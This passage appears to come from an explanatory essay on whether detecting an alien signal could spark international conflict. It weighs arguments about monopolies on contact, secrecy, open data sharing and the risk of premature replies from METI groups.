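Wisian and Traphagan expect governments to ignore a protocol written by scientists when they think vital interests are at stake. The two recommended security measures at observatories, including guarded perimeters. Wisian also proposes binding treaties and jointly run observatories that automatically share their data with every partner country.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would work only in very narrow circumstances. The signal would have to come from a nearby star, be intelligible and rich in information, and be strong enough to carry that information but too weak for smaller telescopes to detect. It would also have to contain physics advanced enough to produce a decisive weapon but simple enough for humans to use soon. They list nine such conditions. If each independently had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting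 all nine would be 1 in 512.

A discovery also makes listening easier. The first detection may need a huge general-purpose telescope, but once astronomers know the direction and frequency, a much simpler receiver will usually do. Wright and colleagues estimate that one would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. A two-way conversation would take decades at least, long enough for rivals to build their own equipment. Posting guards at an observatory to prevent panic could instead cause it, because other countries might conclude that the observatory had found something.

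In *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* (Cooper 2022), Wisian replies that "it's perception that matters". A government could start a conflict because it wrongly believed a rival had a monopoly, so showing that a real monopoly is unlikely doesn't remove the danger. Wright and colleagues accept this, but it makes secrecy seem a worse remedy. They recommend publishing data openly and teaching officials in advance what a detection would probably involve. Michaud points out that this plan could fail if a military or intelligence agency detected the signal first and kept it secret.

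Wright and colleagues add that governments afraid of a monopoly on contact would have more reason to fear a successful METI group than a passive detection. After a passive detection, governments can still decide together who should speak for Earth. A successful METI group would already have chosen the first message and would, at least initially, be the only party in contact.

Both sides favour sharing data widely, and under the Academy's declaration, discoverers should publish theirs. This would reduce the danger of a war over the signal, but everyone with a transmitter would also know where to aim. Vakoch predicts a "cacophony of responses" that nobody could prevent. If 20 groups could reply and each had a 5% chance of doing so before the consultations finished, the chance of at least one early reply would again be 64%.
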